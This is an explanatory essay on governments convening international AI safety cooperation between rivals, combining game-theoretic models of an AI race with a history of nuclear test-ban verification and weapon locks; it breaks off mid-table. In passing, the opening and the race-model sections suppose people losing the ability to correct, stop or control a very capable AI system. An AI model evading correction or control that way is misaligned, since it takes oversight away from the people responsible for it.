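# Governments as convenors of international AI safety cooperation, including between rival states

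## What a government does when it convenes, and why rivals attend

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and to measure and limit the harm they can do. Countries can do much of this work at home, but some of the problems cross borders. A model from one country can help somebody in another plan a cyberattack, and if people lose the ability to correct or stop a very capable system, the damage may spread beyond the country that built it. Since 2023, governments have tried to bring scientists, officials and companies from several countries together to work on such problems through a series of AI summits, a network of government testing bodies and, in 2026, talks between the United States and China. Governments had organized similar efforts before on nuclear weapons, smallpox and spaceflight, in several cases with their main rival.

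Convening power is the ability to get parties who would not otherwise meet into one room to discuss one agenda. Universities and foundations can have it as well as governments. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Convening the key stakeholders*, a guide for hosts of policy dialogues, traces it to professional networks, technical reputation and a track record in the field, all of which a good university has. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Superpowers of Convening* describes foundations as especially able to bring people together across places, sectors and generations.

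### The convenor's tools

Anyone with a good reputation and a budget can send invitations, set an agenda, pay for travel and research, and supply a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare papers and follow up on commitments between meetings. The secretariat is easy to undervalue. Brookings' *The world needs better convening that fosters collective action* examines nine multi-donor funds that the World Bank has set up since 2013, all of which began as ideas in other forums, such as the G7, the G20 and the UN General Assembly. Outside partners typically ask the Bank to host such funds because it can bring the parties together and already has the systems and support services, so they don't have to build a new organisation.

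A government usually has more money than a university or a charity, and a minister is more likely to answer another minister than a professor. Governments also have legal permission to share, access to secret information and the power to get companies to take part, which private convenors mostly lack altogether.

Legal permission matters because antitrust law forbids competitors to make certain agreements that restrain trade, and company lawyers read it cautiously. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how this has hindered efforts to counter distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, which can transfer part of its ability. Six large American companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter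 distillation. In 2014, when companies had the same fear about cybersecurity, American regulators announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing information about threats. Private plaintiffs could still sue, so Congress put the protection into a statute in 2015. A bill from July 2026 would similarly let AI companies share information about listed security risks, and even agree to delay a release, provided that they can prove good faith and, for a delay, notify the Justice Department first.

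The article comes from people who helped shape that bill, so its account of how badly companies need it is an advocate's account. The Trump administration was less sympathetic when AI companies asked for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses four AI companies of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether safety cooperation needs any exemption. Only a legislature or a regulator can end that uncertainty. They can also permit companies to work against a rival state as easily as with one, and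 the first risk the bill lists is the theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

A government can share classified information that some AI safety research needs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of a study of what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure. The researchers may need details of that infrastructure that a university has no authority to share with foreigners. How much a government can safely share with a rival depends on the problem.

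A charity or a government can ask companies to attend, but companies know that the government can also regulate them. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, as Just Security recounts, and the executive branch put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

### Kinds of joint work and kinds of meeting

A convenor can aim for very different amounts of joint work. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for cases where parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI, without any joint effort to act on it. "Collaboration" is the joint pursuit of a shared goal, such as a testing exercise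 that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. (AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks.) "Cooperation" covers both. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars use the three words differently, but the distinction is useful because a minister can sign a statement without changing anything at home, whereas a joint test requires each side to expose its staff and methods to the other.

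Diplomats also classify meetings by who attends. Track one talks are between officials, track two talks are between private experts, and track 1.5 talks include both. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010), a handbook for mediators, also uses "track 1.5" for cases where officials authorise a private person to act as their go-between. Private experts can sometimes talk to people whom officials cannot easily meet. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gives the example of Ahrar al-Sham, an armed group in Syria. American officials might find it politically difficult to meet its leaders, but private Americans can. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers informal talks useful when official channels have failed, and also when those channels work but need fresh ideas. Officials sometimes talk informally too. NTI describes a hike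 near Lake Geneva on which Soviet officials and their counterparts made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Unofficial talks can also prepare the ground for official ones. Parties to a dispute are seldom ready to negotiate while they think they can win outright. Burgess and Burgess recommend track two talks at that stage, because private contacts can build relationships and show each side that a way out exists. They were writing about violent conflicts, but a state that expects to win a technology race outright is similarly reluctant to negotiate.

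Track two is less independent of governments than it looks. A government can stop it by refusing passports or visas, and in repressive countries the participants may be in danger when they go home. It isn't cheap either. According to Carnegie, one such process, the Middle East Dialogue, holds two or three meetings in the region every year and employs three or four people to brief officials afterwards. Still, private convenors occasionally achieve much more than their limited tools would suggest. The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began with informal dialogue between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels and ended up running the peace talks.

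### Why a rival would come

Bucknall and colleagues collect several reasons why states work with rivals on strategic technology.

- Some risks are beyond any one state's power to manage, such as crime that crosses borders, and so the United States and China have agreed to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency together.
- Other risks fall only if all the main parties act, which is how the paper explains the agreement of November 2024 between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
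- The leader in a technology may give some of it away out of self-interest, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- Rivals may want to make each other more predictable, and the Open Skies Treaty served that end by letting its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.
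- A project may cost more than one state can pay or need skills that it lacks, as with the International Space Station.

These are examples of cooperation that took place, so they don't show how often states had the same reasons to cooperate and stayed away. Pooling resources also doesn't guarantee good results. ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, was nine years behind schedule when the paper appeared.

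Scientists often work with foreign colleagues simply because those colleagues know something useful. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than the researchers of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans who work on AI safety. The two governments had done far less with each other. The question of why rivals attend is therefore mainly about states, and a worked example shows what a meeting can do for them.

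### Two states and one decision

Suppose two states, A and B, must each either join shared safety work or race ahead alone, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's figure first.

| | B joins | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B joins. On average, joining is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so joining is better when p is above one half.

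At p = 0.4, A expects 2.2 from joining and 2.4 from racing, so it races, even though the outcome it likes best is both joining. At p = 0.6, it expects 2.8 from joining and 2.6 from racing, so it joins. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but A now thinks B is more likely to join. A meeting can change A's estimate, for instance if B's officials bring a budget and a list of named staff. B makes the same calculation about A. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together while either can catch a rabbit alone. It is also called a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

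If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, while joining is still worth 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 1 more whatever p is, even if A is certain that B will join. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill alone does not stop both states from racing and getting 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by joining.

Monitoring and penalties can make racing less attractive. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer half the time, and the penalty lowers its payoff by 4. Its expected payoff drops from 5 to 3, which returns the two states to the first game, where trust matters. If the expected loss is less than 1, racing is still the better choice at every p.

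### Which game AI resembles

Researchers disagree about whether rival states can cooperate on AI safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international legal duty to regulate AI, but it describes the world as being in a prisoner's dilemma and stresses how hard cooperation is when no third party can enforce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" because the temptation to break out of it and reach superintelligence first would be too strong.

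*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premises of that argument undermine its conclusion. Superintelligence means an AI system that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be disastrous for its owner. States that understand this would rather hold back together than race together, and would race only if they expected the other side to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order as the first table above, from best to worst: joint restraint, racing alone, a joint race, and restraint alone.

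*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows how one model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thought in most work. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c, which represents accidents, misuse or war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), but also brings the loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if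 c is larger.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the result depends on whether leaders think the shared cost, c, is above or below 2. Even the better game can end in a race, because once one country has accelerated, the other incurs c whatever it does and gains nothing by caution.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation using the chance that the winner loses control of its system. If leaders think losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If they think it is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed 50%. A commenter objected that some decision-makers may value winning much more than the post assumes, perhaps because they hope superintelligence will greatly extend their own lives.

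States may also differ in strength. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, prefers to race. Near-equality is dangerous too in their model, since the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are neck and neck. (Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

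These models can't settle the dispute, because the result depends on how likely and how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be, which a table can't show. A convenor can therefore help by raising each side's trust that the other will join, or by getting both sides to accept the same evidence about the danger, which may change the game itself. The subject of the meeting also matters. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, two states that cannot agree to slow down might still agree on how to test their models.

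Repeated meetings should help, since a state that cheats this year can expect to be punished next year. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the standard model of repeated games doesn't account for AGI arriving only once and ending the game. In their adapted model, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the normal pace of development brings large benefits in the meantime. Punishment also requires someone to notice the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies, though they think the results might carry over to the United States and China. The companies always race when the risk is low, always hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when each company can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, and a longer delay lets a cheat build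 a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

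## Scientists and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced the problem of hidden cheating when they began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. Public demand for a ban had been growing since 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. A state that went on testing in secret could improve its weapons while its rivals kept their word, so in the summer of 1958 the three governments sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected.

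The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the purpose of the experts' meeting before it began. At arms talks in London in 1957, Britain had proposed that technical experts study how to supervise a ban. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, recount that the Soviet Union refused to send any until governments had settled the ban's length and terms. In March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. President Eisenhower replied by again proposing a meeting of experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower wrote back that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev accepted on 9 May. According to Richards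 and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets took Eisenhower's words to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

### The Conference of Experts

The conference met from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western delegation led by an American, James Fisk. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own delegation. Herbert Scoville, a CIA official, wrote shortly afterwards in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written.

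The Western scientists had instructions to discuss detection and leave the decision to stop testing to their governments. The State Department had sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviets brought a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The Soviets spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The Western side refused, and the Soviets gave way after asking for a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow.

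After that the scientists changed one another's minds. The Soviets presented theoretical figures for the distance at which a listening post could hear an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with small changes. The Soviets were more reluctant to let aircraft collect radioactive dust, presumably because they feared spying, but after several weeks they agreed to flights over their territory in Soviet planes with foreign observers on board.

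By the end, the experts agreed that they could detect explosions of one kiloton or more in the air, up to a height of at least 30 kilometres, by combining sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.) Sound also travels extremely well through the oceans. A deep underground explosion gives off none of these signals, so a distant monitor has to rely on the shaking of the ground.

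### Why a small explosion resembles an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air, and the ground at a distant station should first move up when it arrives. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing rock outward in some directions and pulling it inward in others, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. A clear first movement down at one trustworthy station is enough to rule out an explosion.

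This works reasonably well for large explosions. But the ground is never still, and a weak P-wave grows gradually out of the background noise, so a seismologist often can't tell which way it began. There are also far more small earthquakes than large ones. In 1962 American scientists estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4, magnitudes they then equated with explosions of 19 and 2 kilotons. Catching tests as small as 2 kilotons therefore means ruling out about four times as many earthquakes as catching only those of 19 kilotons or more, and doing so from weaker signals.

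The number of stations depends heavily on how small a test the network must identify. The experts decided that five stations should clearly record the first ground movement. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110, with help from existing earthquake stations. The Western scientists objected that a host country could swap a few wires at its own station and make an upward movement look like a downward one.

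William Penney, the head of the British group, suggested a compromise with a five-kiloton target, and the conference adopted a version of it. The network would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each land post would need some 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil. The experts expected the network to identify at least 90% of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 events a year that might be explosions, while the Americans estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events to look for fresh tunnels or mine shafts, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The scientists did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with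 a veto for each member.

Scoville considered the Soviet acceptance of inspection in principle the most important concession of the conference. He reported that many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to test in secret while the West stopped testing, but that every Western representative he asked had dropped this suspicion by the end. The Soviets had pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which a country planning to evade detection would have been unlikely to do. He predicted that the Soviets would openly end a testing halt rather than risk being caught violating it. They did so in August 1961, but only after secretly preparing a very large series of tests.

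The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower welcomed its conclusions, especially because Soviet experts shared them, and offered to negotiate a treaty. He also offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of the talks if the Soviets did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating on 31 October 1958, after each had carried out more tests in the intervening weeks.

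### How the agreed finding came apart

The experts based everything they said about identifying underground nuclear explosions on one American test, a 1.7-kiloton shot named Rainier in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first movement was harder to read. An explosion of a given size would therefore resemble weaker earthquakes than scientists had thought, and weaker earthquakes are much more common. An American working group concluded that the conference's statements about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

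The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how senior officials discussed this on 30 December. Fisk told them that the new data were considerably better than Rainier's but still very uncertain, and that further tests could move the figures in either direction. The officials worried that the press would get the story first, but they agreed to wait and show the data to the Soviets on 5 January as a matter of good faith. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight the control system had to be. Seismologists couldn't answer that, because it depended on how much risk the government would accept.

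The Soviets refused to consider the data, saying the instruments weren't the type the conference had specified. When scientists from both sides met in late 1959, the Soviets added better objections. Fewer than 30 of the stations had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also included readings from places 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth scatters the waves and makes any explosion look weaker than it is.

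Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had found a possible way to cheat, which was to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb that explodes in tightly packed rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought that hiding nine tenths of the apparent yield was more realistic, and chemical explosions in cavities later supported the principle but gave a factor below 300. The Soviets conceded that the theory was sound but asked for proof that anyone could use it in practice. They also wondered why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. The meeting ended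 without a joint statement, and each delegation attached its own views to a report of the proceedings.

The revision was less accurate than the finding it replaced. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s the number for those two countries was approximately zero, according to Richards and Zavales. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated the network's sensitivity. During the 1960s seismologists also learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing different kinds of wave. When the two produce P-waves of the same strength, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have been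 about ten times as sensitive as the United States said it needed. By 1965 a project to dig such a cavity for a 100-ton explosion had spent over $3.2 million and hadn't started construction.

The agreed finding rested on one explosion and its replacement on two, because only two of the Hardtack II shots gave usable records. Nobody had asked the 1958 conference about deliberate evasion, and it had set no procedure for revising its conclusions. Jacobson and Stein considered three options. Governments could let a panel of scientists change the control system as knowledge improved, but then a treaty that allowed 20 inspections a year might one day require hundreds. They could hold regular reviews, which would amount to negotiating again. Or each government could rely on its own instruments, which is much easier to agree on but may work only between two sides that can both afford them. An agreement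 on AI would also be difficult to revise as knowledge improved, and would probably need revising more often.

### The treaty of 1963

By 1961 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The United States wanted 20, and the Soviet Union offered three. American researchers then found fewer Soviet earthquakes than expected and better ways to record weak signals, and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev stayed at two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

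Kennedy also needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and critics there could quote years of official testimony on how easily the Soviets might cheat. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried once more for a complete ban and asked that Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, meet his Soviet colleagues. The Soviets replied that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

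A few days later the negotiators turned to a draft that did not cover underground tests. Foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It has no provisions for monitoring posts or inspectors, because each side would monitor the other with its own instruments. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades six countries set off more than 1,500 nuclear explosions underground.

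### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. To enforce it, each government had to measure the size of the other's explosions as well as detect them, and the rock at the two main test sites made that difficult. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground shakes. If m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, the relations that Richards and Zavales give are:

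- for the Nevada test site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- for the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

At exactly 150 kilotons, log Y is about 2.18, which gives a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. The magnitudes differ because the rock around the bomb and along the path of the waves is different. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would calculate about 470 kilotons and report a gross violation by a country that had kept to the limit. Analysts can avoid this error by using an independent method to measure at least one explosion at the other side's site.

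The two governments did not try that until 1988. In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, they sent specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats with the verification dispute that was holding up ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the two sides decided to compare their methods on real bombs. They committed to the experiment at the Washington summit in December 1987, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in 1988. The same laboratories worked together much more widely after the Cold War.

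The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists and technicians there to measure its yield (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with Americans there to do the same. The host country also took its own on-site measurements each time.

The Americans wanted to make their own method, CORRTEX, routine. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses that bounce back from the crushed end show how much cable is left at each instant. This gives the radius of the shock wave over time. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave at any given distance, so engineers can estimate the yield from the readings.

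Analysts can use a simple scaling rule to estimate an explosion's yield from its shock wave. In the same rock, an explosion with eight times the yield produces a shock wave that develops in the same way, but with all distances and times doubled, because two is the cube root of eight. In an invented example, a one-kiloton explosion pushes its shock wave out 3 metres in half a millisecond, and a new explosion pushes its own out 15 metres in 2.5 milliseconds. If the other readings also match after an analyst divides the new explosion's distances and times by five, its yield is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 kilotons. Real rock varies, so analysts also need to know what the ground around the bomb is made of.

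Scientists could check the yield using distant seismic stations. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekström (1989) used body and surface waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, well below the limit.

On the day of the second explosion, the White House said in another statement, now in the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that Moscow should now accept it. Scientists had hardly had time to study the second set of readings, and Lamb describes such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones. The White House was arguing for a position it already held. The two governments still negotiated a new verification protocol that gave each the right to measure the other's larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. Both militaries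 had already let the other side's technicians and cables into their test sites for the experiment, which must have made a permanent right of access easier to accept.

### Twenty years of preparation

During the deadlock of 1962, Sweden had suggested using existing seismological stations for monitoring. Its delegate Alva Myrdal pointed out that some 800 were already operating around the world, and argued that scientists would rather add a task to their normal research than staff a network whose only purpose was to police a treaty. Neither superpower took this up at the time, but in 1976 Sweden proposed a standing group of experts, mostly seismologists, to work out how countries could pool their data. The forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament, the main international forum for arms control, set up what is usually called the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July that year (Conference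 on Disarmament, 1991).

Unlike the experts of 1958, this group worked under long mandates, with no deadline of a few weeks and no pending treaty that depended on its answer. It chose its own leaders, relied on national institutes for staff and equipment, and tested its ideas in practice.

The group's first worldwide trial, in 1984, used the telecommunications network of the world's weather services, according to the Conference on Disarmament. Stations sent mainly short lists of measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well, which would let other countries' scientists check a reading for themselves. The second trial ran for six weeks in 1991. Britain sent experimental international data centres a report of every disturbance detected by its station at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, a defence minister told Parliament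 (Hansard, 1992). The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 and was close to a working version of the final system. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the technologies then under discussion for a complete ban.

Negotiations on that ban had opened in Geneva in January 1994, under a mandate that included taking the group's work into account. By September the diplomats had a 95-page draft with over a thousand pairs of brackets around wording they hadn't agreed on, the Acronym Institute reports. France and Britain still wanted to keep the right to conduct some tests for safety. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, and 71 states signed it on 24 September, the day it opened for signature, according to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Background Document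 by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2001).

The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously to an international centre, and 120 auxiliary stations, which supply recordings on request. The total of 170 matches the upper figure the Geneva experts gave in 1958. The primary stations alone can detect events of about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, better than anyone in 1960 expected from all 170. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans and sample the air for radioactive material.

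### What the scientists changed

Jacobson and Stein concluded that whether governments would establish control was a political and diplomatic question, which science could help answer but not settle. They had interviewed many of the American participants and apparently no Soviet ones, so they knew much more about Washington than about Moscow, but later events mostly support their conclusion. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963, yet a complete ban took almost thirty more years. The Soviet leadership changed between 1974 and 1988, while the physical relation between an explosion's shock wave and its yield stayed the same.

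Governments also used technical talks for their own purposes. Eisenhower's advisers were divided over a test ban, and Jacobson and Stein argue that expert meetings appealed to them because supporters and opponents of a ban could both agree to hold one. Kennedy's administration mostly favoured a ban and had much less use for such meetings. It had come to doubt that scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting. Soviet diplomats had once had to retract statements their own scientists had made in a joint research group.

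But political will doesn't explain the contents of the agreements very well. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a complete ban, and neither got one, partly because official experts kept overstating how hard it would be to police. Kennedy's treaty bans tests in the air and the oceans, where the experts of 1958 had agreed that detection was fairly easy, but not underground, where they had come to disagree. Space is an exception, since the treaty bans tests there even though American officials thought they were hard to detect. A more accurate estimate in 1959 might have reduced the number of inspections that Washington demanded. It is impossible to know whether Khrushchev would then have signed, because the Americans never proposed few enough inspections to find out.

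It seems that leaders decided when to agree, while the state of the science affected how much they could agree on and how easily they could defend the agreement at home. This is a good argument for starting technical work long before governments are ready to sign. The Group of Scientific Experts spent more than seventeen years on a monitoring system before the negotiators needed one. The treaty is still not in force because the United States and several other countries whose ratification it requires have never ratified it, but the monitoring stations are running.

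## Sharing nuclear safety devices and opening nuclear laboratories

The joint experiment of 1988 let each superpower check on the other. At other times the United States went further and helped rivals keep their nuclear weapons and materials under control. It described to the Soviet Union a lock that stops people from arming a weapon without permission, and it sent scientists from its weapons laboratories to work with their counterparts in Russia and China.

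### A lock on the bomb

The United States developed the lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), out of concern about nuclear weapons stationed with its allies. By the early 1960s it had placed many in Western Europe, some of them on missiles and aircraft that allied forces operated. American law left the decision to use them to the president, but an ally or a disturbed soldier might have been physically able to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

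Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

- to stop an individual psychotic
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
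- to make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner expected the available equipment to work well against psychotics and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The equipment could not fully achieve the last aim, which required a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the most extensive of five options, covering all the weapons assigned to NATO at a cost of about $23 million.

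Most bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Bombs that were hard to convert would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which someone had to insert before the weapon would work. Commanders could keep the number at any level, from a distant headquarters down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had the number, the weapon was as ready to fire as before and not much harder to misuse.

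Early electromechanical locks took a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible combinations. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. Later locks took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses (the real limits are secret), the thief's chance of success would be one in 100,000.

The rest of the mechanism is mostly classified. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together a likely design from public sources. A bomb needs a high voltage to set off its detonators, and the lock probably interrupts the path that voltage takes. He describes the general principle as finding the one path that every detonation must use and blocking it.

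### What reached the Soviet Union

The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union largely in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. For example, knowing that a combination lock can cover an arming socket is almost no help in building a better bomb.

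The locks became harder to share as they improved. In 1962 Wiesner was already urging the White House to develop an electronic lock that engineers would build into the electronics of every future weapon. Such a lock is much harder to bypass, but an engineer can't explain why without also explaining the weapon's electronics.

The Soviet Union's use of the information is less clear. Bellovin reports that the United States offered the Soviets the technology in 1971 and that they declined because they preferred to have people watch other people. Their system divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. According to other accounts, the Soviet Union developed similar locks of its own. The 1960s transfer is therefore good evidence that rivals can share a safety idea, but much weaker evidence that sharing it made Soviet weapons safer.

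Even the United States was slow to use its own invention. Some of its weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. Its land-based strategic missiles had a control system by then, but Bellovin gives the launch code as eight zeros. (The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a missile.)

### Who got help and who did not

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and withheld it from others. Ding argues that how a government can share a technology depends on how complicated it is. A government can explain a simple device in a speech, but sharing a complicated one also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers gain by practice and can't fully write down. Experts from both countries therefore have to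 work together for some time, and whether they can do so depends on how much they trust each other.

The main cases involving PALs were these:

| Country | Period | Outcome |
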